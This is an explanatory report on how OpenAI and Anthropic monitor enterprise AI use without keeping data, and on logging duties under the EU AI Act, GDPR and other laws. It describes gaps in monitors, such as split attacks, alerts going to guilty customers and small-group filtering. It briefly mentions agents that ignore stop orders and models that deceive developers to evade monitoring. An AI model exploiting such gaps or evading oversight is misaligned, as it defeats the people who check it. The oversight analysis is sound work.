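1. OpenAI's existing safeguards examine each exchange separately, as they already do under ZDR.
2. The content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store it on its own servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.
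3. Automated systems compare related interactions. They look for repeated attempts to get past safeguards, coordination between accounts, threats disguised as routine research, and agents that carry on after someone tells them to stop.
4. If the systems find a risk, the customer receives a full alert. OpenAI receives only its category and severity.
5. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate in its own systems and, if it wants to appeal, may choose to show OpenAI the relevant content.

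Staff may see content only when an image is flagged as apparent child sexual abuse material. US law requires OpenAI to report such material, so it keeps flagged images for manual review, even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR).

OpenAI's description leaves out most of the engineering detail, including what counts as a "related" interaction and the period over which it compares them. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, who pointed out that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it stores something over time. "Zero retention" here therefore means that OpenAI doesn't keep the content, but somebody still keeps it or at least a summary of it.

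Coordination between accounts is especially hard to detect when companies store their records separately. If a thief splits an attack between stolen accounts at two companies, each holding its records under its own keys, software that examines one company's records will cover only half of the attack. OpenAI could compare the signals from both, but if neither half looks suspicious, there will be none to compare.

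The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that OpenAI also hadn't explained how it would handle false positives. This omission matters more if nobody at OpenAI can check a flag. Suppose that one account in 1,000 is misused, and that the system flags 90% of misused accounts and 0.1% of the rest. Just over half of the flagged accounts would be innocent. A reviewer who could read the conversations might clear most of those quickly. If reviewers saw only a category and a severity level, OpenAI would have to either act on flags that are wrong about half the time or wait for each customer to explain the activity.

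The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that OpenAI was testing the system with early customers when it announced it, and cites Bloomberg as saying that they included Microsoft and Databricks. OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September, but it is unclear whether it kept to that schedule. The system is for eligible businesses and API users, and Axios reported that consumer ChatGPT plans were not included.

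According to Metz, by late November OpenAI was also running early tests of "private inference", which would hide prompts and responses from the company even while its model processes them. That would go further than zero data retention (ZDR), under which OpenAI's systems can read the content as it passes through. Any screening would then have to run inside the protected environment.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

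Anthropic announced its own system on 1 September and opened a public beta on 23 November. For a bank that uses all the protections, it works like this:

1. Claude answers the request, and Anthropic's real-time classifiers still apply.
2. The prompts and outputs go to the bank's own storage at Amazon or Google, and the temporary copies are deleted.
3. The bank keeps the records for 30 days under its own encryption keys, access rules and audit logs.
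4. Automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials.
5. If they find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case" for the bank. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, lists its contents as the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts.
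6. Anthropic receives an alert too, but can't open the transcripts.
7. The bank's security staff read them and report back to Anthropic. On Anthropic's own platform they have seven calendar days to respond.

The Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). So the bank can send it to its security team's existing alert software without copying an applicant's passport into another system.

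Metz reports that Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service, will do "occasional 15-minute scans" of the stored data. This could mean that each scan lasts 15 minutes or that it covers 15 minutes of traffic. The thief who runs two unnecessary credit checks a day would leave almost nothing to find in 15 minutes of traffic, but a scan that ran for 15 minutes over a month's records might well reveal the pattern. Anthropic describes a rolling window across sessions, which suggests that each scan covers more than a few minutes of traffic.

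On Amazon Bedrock and Google's platform, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data never leave its environment. Support for Microsoft Foundry was planned but not yet available when the beta opened. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud company for storing and moving the data. For the bank this is a small expense. Even if it saved the complete input at every step, 30 days of records would take up about 0.8 terabytes, which would cost roughly $240 a year at the price assumed earlier.

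In its September announcement, Anthropic offers customer storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review as separate options. If a bank sets up only its own storage, Anthropic's human reviewers may still be able to read its records.

Abdullahi reports that the beta also excludes code-execution containers, uploaded files, batch job results and session data from Claude Managed Agents, as well as workspaces set up for US health-privacy rules. If the onboarding agent uploads passport scans as separate files, the arrangement the bank adopted to protect the most sensitive part of the trace might not cover it.

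### Who gets zero retention in the meantime

Until they move to the new system, eligible customers can use the three versions of Fable with zero retention. Anthropic's list of covered models limits this option to a customer's "own internal business applications". The bank's onboarding agent might qualify, since clerks operate it. A chatbot for applicants probably would not, although some products built on Claude may extend the option to their own business customers. The option's terms don't mention Claude Mythos. On Amazon's services, the option runs until 31 December 2026, and Anthropic can withdraw it earlier in response to misuse.

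Smaller customers have fewer choices. The June rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. A two-person accounting firm may hold files as private as a bank's, but the design came out of talks with more than 100 large or specialised customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system.

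Anthropic also asks for more records where it expects more danger. It requires everyone in its cyber verification programme to accept data retention, so that it can watch for misuse. It exempts organisations that already have zero retention for Fable or Mythos, but only for internal use.

### Human and automated review

Anthropic acknowledges that human reviewers still add to automated monitoring by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. According to Help Net Security, customers objected only to having Anthropic's employees do the review, because many firms work under rules about who may see legally privileged documents, confidential market information or drug-safety reports.

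Letting the customer review its own flags therefore meets a legal need, and it often improves the review because the customer can check facts that Anthropic's reviewers could only guess at. If the software flags 40 credit checks without matching applications, for example, the bank's staff can look up whether the clerk was on duty and whether the applications were entered late.

The provider has a different advantage, because it sees attacks on many customers. A provider's reviewer who has seen the same odd series of requests at nine other companies may recognise it at the bank in seconds, while the bank's security officer is seeing it for the first time. If the provider gets only categories, it can count how many customers had a similar alert in the same week, but it can't compare the wording. Customers could partly make up for this by sharing confirmed attacks with the applicants' data removed.

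In August, Gogia said the two companies disagreed about evidence. By his account, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case records and the provider to keep the alert. With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic has largely adopted the position he attributed to OpenAI, at least for eligible businesses.

### Studying groups instead of conversations

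Reviewers investigate particular cases, but a provider also needs to know how people use its models in general. Anthropic introduced Clio, a system for this, in December 2024. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries whose numbers are close. The model then writes a title and description for each group and arranges similar groups under broader headings.

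Anthropic says that Clio protects privacy by applying minimum group sizes and automatically checking that its results don't reveal information about individuals or small groups of customers. Employees have no access to the raw conversations.

The minimum group size protects people with unusual conversations, but it also hides rare misuse. If the bank ran such a system over its traces and dropped every group with fewer than 25 clerks or applicants, it would probably notice the surname error, which affects many applicants. But it would drop the thief's credit checks, because they all come from one account.

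Clio can still find large-scale misuse. In 2024, it revealed a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation had broken Anthropic's rules. Removing the network required identifying the accounts, and Anthropic said at the time that a small number of authorised staff could link results back to accounts for safety enforcement. Clio therefore hides users' identities from researchers who study general use, but not from these enforcement staff.

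Later work has tried to replace careful filtering with a mathematical guarantee. In 2025, researchers at Google proposed Urania, a system similar to Clio that uses differential privacy. The idea is to add enough randomness that the results would be almost as likely if any one record were missing. In its basic form, for any two collections *D* and *D*′ that differ by one record, and any set of possible results *S*, a system *A* must satisfy

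Pr[*A*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*A*(*D*′) in *S*]

A smaller ε gives more privacy. If ε is 0.5, including one conversation makes any result at most about 1.65 times as likely. To publish the size of a group at that level of privacy, a standard method adds random noise with a standard deviation of about 2.8. A group of 1,000 conversations would still appear as roughly 1,000, but a group of three might appear as zero or six. The main advantage of this guarantee over instructions to leave out private details is that it holds even if the model that writes the summaries makes a mistake. However, it is no better than a minimum group size for finding a single thief.

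Anthropic still works with grouped summaries. Every summary in its 2026 pilot with outside researchers was checked manually, which suggests that the company doesn't yet rely on automatic filters alone when it shares results externally.

### What moving the records leaves unsettled

When customers store the records, fewer companies hold an applicant's file, and a breach or a curious reviewer at Anthropic would no longer expose it. But the records are as complete as before. They still include every prompt and output for 30 days, including details about the husband who never applied for an account.

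People inside the customer's organisation may even read more records. Companies on Claude's enterprise plan can retrieve employees' chats, uploaded files and projects through a separate tool, the Compliance API. Anthropic is also testing access to sessions from its agents Claude Code and Cowork. Transcripts of sessions on employees' own machines remain available for six years unless the company sets a different period or has zero retention for those sessions. For a bank clerk, the employer's access to six years of transcripts may matter more than whether Anthropic or the bank stores the 30 days of records.

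*The customer has to staff the alert queue.* A law firm with one IT manager, unlike a large bank, has no security team on duty every night. Anthropic's seven-day deadline gives the firm some time, but the cloud takeover in Anthropic's September cases took three hours. Real-time classifiers may stop part of such an attack, but a Safety Case that nobody reads until Monday will mostly help explain it afterwards. Gogia argues that zero retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer. He also warned that OpenAI's system isn't a forensic record. The customer therefore has to make sure its own logs are enough to reconstruct what happened.

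The customer who holds the records may be the wrongdoer. Suppose a small trading company is a front for criminals who use Claude to plan data thefts. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the alert would go to the criminals, who also hold the transcripts and the key. They would learn that they had been flagged, and could delete the evidence or report that the flag was a mistake. Anthropic would know that an alert existed and could suspend the account, but it couldn't check their explanation. OpenAI's system has the same gap. Customers may share content to support an investigation, but guilty ones will rarely do so.

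The harm can also come from a legitimate company. If the bank's managers told the agent to find excuses to refuse applicants from one country, the records would show it, but the managers would control the records. Discrimination is also outside the categories of misuse that Anthropic publicly names, which are mainly cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen credentials.

Providers can reduce this risk by checking customers before granting eligibility, and by requiring storage in which nobody can alter or delete records before the 30 days are over. After a serious alert, they could also let customers keep access only if an independent reviewer can see the flagged transcripts. This would preserve most of the privacy gain, because the reviewer would open only a few transcripts for a stated reason, as in a targeted check.

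Outsiders can't yet verify OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that a company's systems may be able to read data that its employees can't. Software must unlock the content to scan it. When the comparison appeared in early September, neither company had published an independent audit or its criteria for judging behaviour unsafe. Neither had said whether a court could obtain logs on a customer's servers in a lawsuit against the AI company.

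Customers should want more than a provider's promise about how it handles their data. Abdullahi reports that OpenRouter, which passes its users' requests on to many AI providers, recently dropped three of them and removed 125 connections from its zero-retention list after researchers found that some prompts had been exposed or sent through undisclosed third parties.

One technical answer is confidential computing, in which a processor runs a program in protected memory that even the machine's owner can't read. Remote attestation lets a customer, such as a bank, check which program is running. The processor computes a hash of the program, the same kind of short code that protects a log against tampering, and signs it with a key built into the hardware. The bank compares the hash with that of a version it has approved and releases its decryption key only if they match. If someone adds a line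 that copies passport scans to another server, the hash changes and the bank withholds the key.

In his talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on privacy-preserving infrastructure, argues that such methods give stronger guarantees than policy alone. He also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Each update changes the hash, so someone must approve the new version before the bank releases its key again. Providers also have good reason to keep their detection rules secret from attackers, so customers can't simply read the code. An independent auditor could inspect it confidentially and publish the approved hash.

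The bank could limit what leaves its systems without understanding the detection software. If an alert may contain only one of 20 categories and one of five severity levels, there are 100 possible messages. Each alert then carries less than seven bits of information, about as much as one typed letter, not counting what its timing and the account name reveal. A simple filter under the bank's control could reject anything longer. A free-text field, by contrast, could hold all of an applicant's details.

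None of this would show the bank whether the monitoring catches misuse. To test that, the bank could agree with the provider to stage harmless misuse, such as 60 series of fake credit checks on invented people, each spread over several weeks. If the software flagged all 60, the bank could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that it misses less than about 5% of that kind of misuse.

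## Laws that require logging and monitoring

Some laws impose duties on the bank, so it can't settle every question about its records by weighing benefits against drawbacks. A duty to log requires a system to produce records and somebody to keep them. A duty to monitor requires somebody to use those records, or other evidence, to check how the system is working. A duty to report applies only after something has gone wrong. A company can fulfil one of these duties and breach another. For example, if the bank archived every trace but never looked at any, it would be logging without monitoring.

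### The chain of duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains all three duties, but most of them apply only to "high-risk" systems. This legal category covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I) and certain uses of AI in eight areas, including biometrics, employment and essential services (Annex III). National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines on the Classification* lists all eight areas.

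| Article | Who must act | What the article requires | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | Logging |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for an appropriate period of at least six months | Logging |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls for the same minimum period | Logging |
| 26(5) | Deployer | Monitor the system's operation, following the provider's instructions, and suspend use if it may be dangerous | Monitoring |
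| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, under a written plan | Monitoring |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days | Reporting |

The EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I, under the amending regulation reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The regulation's preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

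The postponement covers the chapter containing Articles 12, 19 and 26, but not Articles 72 and 73, which cover monitoring and incident reporting. Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry *European Union* therefore lists those two duties as applicable to some regulated products since 2 August 2026. That reading is doubtful, because the rule that makes those products high-risk doesn't apply until August 2028. The corresponding rule for Annex III applies from 2 December 2027, so the bank should plan for that date.

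An agent that the bank puts into service before then may be exempt from the rules for longer. The Act applies to existing high-risk systems only if their design changes significantly after the starting date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption may not last long, since the bank will probably replace the agent's underlying model or add tools within a year or two. The amendment doesn't specify whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

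### What Article 12 leaves open

According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". It must be able to record events relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may become dangerous or undergo a substantial modification, helping the provider to monitor it after release, and helping the deployer to monitor its operation. The article doesn't require a record of every word. For the bank's agent, a reasonable reading might be:

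| Purpose | Events the bank would probably need to record | Material it could probably leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks and substantial modifications | Changes of model, instructions or tools; blocked tool calls; documents flagged for hidden instructions | The text of documents that raised no flag |
| Monitoring by the provider | The outcome of each application, errors, and corrections by compliance officers | Images of passports |
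| Monitoring by the deployer | Each credit query, with its time and target, and the name of the officer who approved the note | Most of the agent's reasoning |

The law sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as a camera that searches for faces in a crowd. These systems must log the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. This suggests that legislators deliberately let providers of all other systems choose which events to log.

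That freedom is limited by the requirement that the system be able to record events over its whole lifetime, so it would be hard to defend an agent that logged only one application in a thousand. A provider also has to show that the events it chooses to log serve the three purposes. If the bank recorded no credit queries, for example, it could hardly monitor whether the agent was running unnecessary ones.

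The Act also does not require a person to read every log. It separately requires that high-risk systems be designed so that people can oversee them, and that deployers assign competent staff to do so. At the bank, a compliance officer who examines each risk note and can reject it may provide that oversight without opening the trace. The monitoring duties require somebody to learn something from the system's use, but software, complaints and random samples can all contribute. The Act therefore allows the mixture of light recording, automated screening and targeted checks described earlier, but it does not allow targeted checks alone if the system keeps no record between them.

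### Which of the bank's functions are high-risk

The bank's agent does several jobs, and Annex III covers only some of them.

| Function | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing an applicant's face with her passport photograph | No | The Act excludes biometric checks whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be |
| Extracting names and dates from documents | Not by itself | Annex III doesn't list it |
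| Evaluating the creditworthiness of the applicant or her husband | Yes | Annex III lists credit assessment of individuals |
| Evaluating the company's finances | Not by itself | The credit rule covers people, not companies |
| Detecting financial fraud | No | The credit rule contains an exception for it |
| Noting a money-laundering risk | Probably not | Annex III doesn't list such checks by banks, but the answer changes if the note also judges creditworthiness |
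| Evaluating clerks' performance from their traces | Yes | Annex III lists monitoring and evaluation of workers' performance and behaviour |

Credit assessment probably makes the whole agent high-risk. The European Commission's draft guidelines on classification, published in May 2026, aren't binding, but they show how the Commission reads the law. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, they treat linked AI systems as one system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, and this explicitly includes agents that coordinate their actions. The bank therefore couldn't avoid the rules by giving the credit check to a separate sub-agent whose result goes into the same risk note. Under the draft, human involvement doesn't remove high-risk status, so the compliance officer's approval doesn't change the classification.

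The Act exempts some systems in Annex III that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not those that profile people. An automated evaluation of someone's finances is almost certainly profiling. To keep the agent out of the high-risk category, the bank would have to leave credit assessment to a clerk or to a separate system that it treats as high-risk, and make sure the agent doesn't evaluate the result.

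The bank would probably be both deployer and provider. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that an organisation can become a provider by creating an agent for a high-risk purpose, or by using a general-purpose tool for one. If the bank built its onboarding agent on Claude, it would have to meet Articles 12, 19, 72 and 73 as well as Article 26, and couldn't pass these duties to Anthropic.

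Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff to study hiring software, and reached the same conclusion in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. The company that builds an outside model into a high-risk system bears the final responsibility, but it may be unable to get the technical information it needs to show that it complies.

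The amended Act partly addresses this problem by requiring a supplier of models, tools or services used in a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the supplier will give. The bank could use that agreement to obtain the credit agency's logs of the agent's queries, though the Act doesn't specifically list such logs. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt.

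### Keeping the logs for six months

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the wording of the retention rule. A company has to keep only the logs under its control. It must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise.

Six months is much longer than Anthropic's 30 days, but Anthropic's rule is for detecting misuse, whereas the AI Act's is for making a high-risk system traceable. The bank could therefore comply while using a model with zero data retention, as long as it keeps its own log of the agent's actions. It would breach the Act if its only log were a 30-day store of prompts and outputs.

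If the bank kept each log entry for six months, more than 99.9% of complaints would arrive before the relevant entries were deleted, given the delays assumed earlier. But with a million applications a year, the bank would hold entries for 500,000 applications at any time.

How much personal information those entries contain depends on what the bank logs. If the log includes the agent's reasoning, the bank may have to keep that reasoning for six months. The bank can still delete scans and reasoning early, as in the staged schedule above, if the log records only that the agent opened a scan and queried a credit file.

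Article 19 requires financial institutions that are providers to keep the logs as part of the documentation they already maintain under financial-services law, and Article 26 has a similar rule for those that are deployers. Other laws may require banks to keep some of the underlying material for longer. EU anti-money-laundering rules, for example, require banks to keep identity documents for five years after a customer relationship ends. The bank therefore has to keep the passport copy in the customer's file, but it doesn't need a second copy in the trace.

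### Monitoring plans and serious incidents

After the 2026 amendment, Article 72 still requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a monitoring plan and include it in the system's technical documentation. But the Commission no longer has to adopt a binding template for the plan. Instead, it must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules begin to apply to systems like the bank's. According to the preamble, this change lets providers tailor monitoring to their organisation.

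This flexibility suits agents, since a plan written for a medical scanner would be of little use for an agent that reads passports and queries credit files. It also makes weak plans easier to write, because the Act requires active and systematic data collection but sets no sampling rate, maximum delay or acceptable number of missed failures. A bank that tracked only time-outs could describe its monitoring as systematic and still miss the surname error. A good plan would name the failures that matter, such as false credit judgements, and state the smallest error rate each method could detect.

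Deployers have narrower duties. They must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk. A bank can meet this monitoring duty by following the internal-governance rules in financial-services law. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but those rules long predate AI agents, so a bank that follows them may still not check for hidden instructions in a forged document.

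Serious incidents under Article 73 include deaths, serious harm to health or property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A misspelled name does not qualify, but the bank might have to report unlawful discrimination if the agent refused credit more often to people with double surnames and most of them came from Spanish or Portuguese families.

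The general deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, with shorter limits for deaths and for the most disruptive incidents. The provider must also investigate, and must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could hinder a later inquiry into the cause. The bank should therefore stop the agent and preserve its current version before fixing the fault.

The duty depends on a causal link between the system and the harm. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that this link is hard to establish for agents. The harm may come from an interaction between the model, an outside tool and the deployer's settings, and different companies may hold the evidence. The paper adds that the Act doesn't specifically require the provider of a high-risk system to report the result of its investigation.

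### Unfinished standards for logs

Technical standards are meant to turn Article 12 into requirements that engineers can implement. A company that follows a "harmonised" standard, one that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, gains a legal presumption that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. The relevant European draft, prEN 18229-1, refers to the international draft ISO/IEC 24970 for more detail on logging.

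*EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, described both as drafts in December 2025. The ISO draft covers logging during routine operation, automated checks and human intervention. It suggests that logs include error codes, retries, escalations and recovery steps, with user identities only "where privacy permits". It sets no fixed log format, but an annex offers a sample data structure.

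According to VDE, the draft's position is that only logs needed for legal or regulatory purposes should remain in long-term storage, and that outsiders may have access only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion. This supports selective recording, but the provider must still make the hardest choice, which is deciding which of an agent's thousands of steps are relevant events.

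Progress on the AI Act standards has been slow. In May 2026, Data Protection Report named three that had reached public enquiry, a stage at which outsiders can comment on a draft, and the logging standard was not among them. In late November, the European Ombudsman was still pressing the Commission about how standards bodies conduct this work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The bank can use the drafts as a design guide, but following them won't give it a presumption of compliance until the EU cites a final version.

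### Duties that already apply to general-purpose models

Developers of the models that agents run on have had separate duties since 2 August 2025. The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category aimed at the most capable models. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, maintain cybersecurity, and track, document and report serious incidents. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026.

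A voluntary Code of Practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2025, describes how developers can comply. Signatories must monitor a model after release and use what they learn to judge whether its risks remain acceptable. They must also monitor any of their own products that run on the model. The Code's examples of suitable methods include user feedback, rewards for people who find flaws, and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. The Code doesn't require full recording of conversations or a 30-day retention period, so Anthropic's 30-day rule is the company's own choice.

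The Code has more exact rules for incident reporting. Signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably fall under the five-day limit. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Code also requires a more structured account of the incident than the rules for high-risk systems do.

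The Code also requires companies to decide who is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles that a signatory must assign: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. People in these roles must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. These requirements give little guidance on how many traces a company should examine, but clear roles might have helped OpenAI act on the warning signs its staff saw in May.

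### Australia, the United States and China

Australia has the most explicit monitoring rule for AI agents, but it covers only government agencies. An addendum to the Australian Government's technical standard for AI requires agencies to "continuously monitor" individual agents and how they interact with their environment. Agencies should also set up a "control tower", a central system that tracks all agents in real time and keeps audit trails.

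The standard lists what monitoring "may include", such as changes in an agent's goals, conflicts between agents, leaks from memory, failed tool calls and attempts to exceed permissions. An agency could monitor some of these with software that stores no content. The monitoring requirement doesn't set a retention period or require anyone to read complete traces. It also makes no exception for low-risk agents, so an agency would have to continuously monitor even an agent that summarises meetings, though perhaps only for errors and unusual access.

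American state laws focus on reporting. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The largest developers must also publish their safety frameworks and regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that these laws place the main duties on large developers rather than on particular uses of AI. The bank would have no duties under either law for using an agent built on somebody else's model.

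Illinois instead regulates how employers use AI. Since January 2026, an amendment to its Human Rights Act has required them to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal, and has prohibited uses that discriminate. The amendment doesn't itself require employers to log or monitor an agent's runs. California's employment regulations require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. Both states' rules would matter if the bank used an agent to choose its clerks.

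China's Cybersecurity Law, which long predates AI agents, requires network operators, a term that covers most online services, to monitor and record their networks' operation and keep the related logs for at least six months. Under China's 2023 rules on generative AI, a provider that finds a user doing something illegal with its service must also act, for example by restricting the account, keep the relevant records and report to the authorities. The same rules forbid providers from collecting unnecessary personal information. The six-month requirement doesn't generally oblige providers to store conversations, because network logs can show when an account connected to a service without containing everything the user wrote.

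| Rules | Duty to log | Duty to monitor | Duty to report incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Yes, for at least six months | Yes | Yes, normally within 15 days |
| EU, models with systemic risk | No fixed log of use | Yes, with the Code's methods as examples | Yes, within 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Australian standard for agencies | Audit trails recommended | Yes, continuously | Not part of the monitoring requirement |
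| California and New York, large developers | No general log of use | No set method for agents in use | Yes |
| Illinois, AI in employment | No | No | No, but employers must notify workers |
| China, online services and generative AI | Network logs for at least six months | Yes, for network operation | Yes, including illegal use that a provider discovers |

California's definition of a critical incident includes certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. A developer that examines little of what its models do will find few such cases and have little to report. Reporting rules can therefore put careful companies at a disadvantage unless the law also requires monitoring.

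### Whether regulators can see agents in use

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act leaves regulators poorly informed about agents in use. Companies submit much of their information before release. Later updates can be periodic reports, which may be accurate when written but leave out what an agent does after it gains new tools or enters a new setting. Gardhouse and colleagues want regulators to be able to continuously see how agents behave.

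For example, the bank's file might describe an agent that could query one credit database and had passed its tests. If the bank then connected the agent to employees' email, the main risk would change within a day. A yearly report might not mention the change until months later, and then only if the bank recognised its importance.

Against this, one can argue that regulators don't need a constant feed because they can demand logs when they have a reason. Article 21 of the Act requires providers to give authorities access to a high-risk system's automatic logs on a reasoned request. Gardhouse and colleagues themselves list extensive further powers, including full access to documentation and datasets, unannounced inspections and, under certain conditions, access to source code.

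The 2026 amendment gave the Commission's AI Office similar powers over systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The Office can order a company to keep any data needed to check compliance, which works like freezing a rolling buffer. It can also inspect premises and copy records. When it requests information, it must state the purpose, specify what it wants and set a deadline. If national law requires a court's permission for an inspection, the court must check that the measures aren't arbitrary or excessive. The bank's written order for a targeted check has similar limits.

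Financial supervisors, not the AI Office, would supervise the bank's own agent, because the amendment leaves systems provided by financial institutions to them. The Commission supervises the model's developer. After an incident, one authority might therefore obtain the bank's tool calls and another the developer's safety records, and neither would have both unless they shared them.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The requests show that regulators can ask questions without collecting everyone's conversations. But the incidents had already made headlines, so the requests don't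 show that regulators would have discovered them on their own.

An authority with access on request still can't obtain a record of a step that nobody logged or a trace that the company lawfully deleted. It also needs people who can interpret what it receives. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the AI Office had about 125 staff across six units in late 2025, while METR alone employed 30 people to evaluate a much narrower set of risks. According to an open letter that Uuk summarises, the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and the EU should build the capacity to verify those declarations.

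Sending every trace to a regulator would solve few of these problems. It would need even more staff, and it would hold the financial details of people who aren't suspected of anything. Supervisors could instead receive frequent counts of runs, flags, corrections and confirmed failures, along with prompt notice when an agent gains new tools. They could also request a random sample of redacted logs from each bank. It is unclear whether a routine sample counts as a "reasoned request" under Article 21, and a supervisor might have to rely on its inspection powers instead.

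## Laws that limit blanket monitoring

The AI Act requires the bank to keep certain logs, but other laws limit what the logs may contain and how the bank may use them, and set when it must delete them. The broadest of these in Europe is the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016). It applies to any information about an identifiable person, so it protects the clerk, the compliance officer, the applicant and her husband, who all appear in one trace. The bank is the "controller" because it decides why and how to process the data. It must follow the GDPR's principles and, according to the University of Glasgow's *GDPR Principles*, be able to show that it does.

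An AI provider that handles the bank's prompts only on the bank's instructions is a "processor" and has fewer duties than a controller. If the provider also keeps the prompts for its own purposes, to look for misuse, it probably becomes a controller for that use and needs its own justification.

### What the GDPR allows in a log

Under the principle of purpose limitation, the bank may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later use it in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. Keeping traces because they might be useful one day isn't a specified purpose. The bank can still record every run if its stated purpose is "to reconstruct the agent's decision if an applicant disputes it", because it can't know in advance which applicants will complain. If it later wants to use the traces to rank its clerks by speed, it has to show that the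 new purpose is compatible with the old one, given what the clerks could expect and how the ranking might affect them. Otherwise it needs their consent or a law that permits the new use.

Data minimisation limits the bank to the data it needs for each purpose. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in its *Principles of Data Protection*, advises organisations to process personal data only if they could not reasonably achieve the purpose by other means. The bank can count time-outs without using names. It needs the text of an applicant's document to search for hidden instructions, but only while the software is examining the document.

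Software that enforces data minimisation can store too much data. Kahani and colleagues built a tool that blocks tool calls containing unnecessary data, but it also keeps an audit trace of every event it observes, including blocked ones. If a bank's agent tried to add an applicant's health records to a credit query, the tool would block the query, but the records could remain in the audit trace. For each decision, the tool records the rule, the event number, the data type and the action it took. The bank could keep those four items and discard the contents of the blocked call.

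Under the GDPR's storage limitation principle, the bank may not keep data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires. The GDPR sets no fixed period, so the bank has to work one out for each purpose. With the complaint delays assumed earlier, if the bank kept traces for 90 days, it would still have them for 99% of complaints. Keeping full traces for a year would help with the last 1%, but the archive would hold a million applicants' files instead of about 247,000. That is hard to justify for complaints alone. If the bank wants to keep a random sample for a year to check its own screening, it should state that as a separate purpose.

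The bank also needs a legal basis for everything it does with personal data. Consent rarely works for clerks, because employees can seldom refuse their employer freely. Nobody asked the husband for his consent. The GDPR accepts legal obligations as a basis, which covers the records that EU or national law requires. For most other monitoring, the bank would rely on "legitimate interests". It must then name a lawful interest, such as preventing fraud, show that the monitoring is necessary for it, and weigh that interest against the rights and reasonable expectations of the people concerned.

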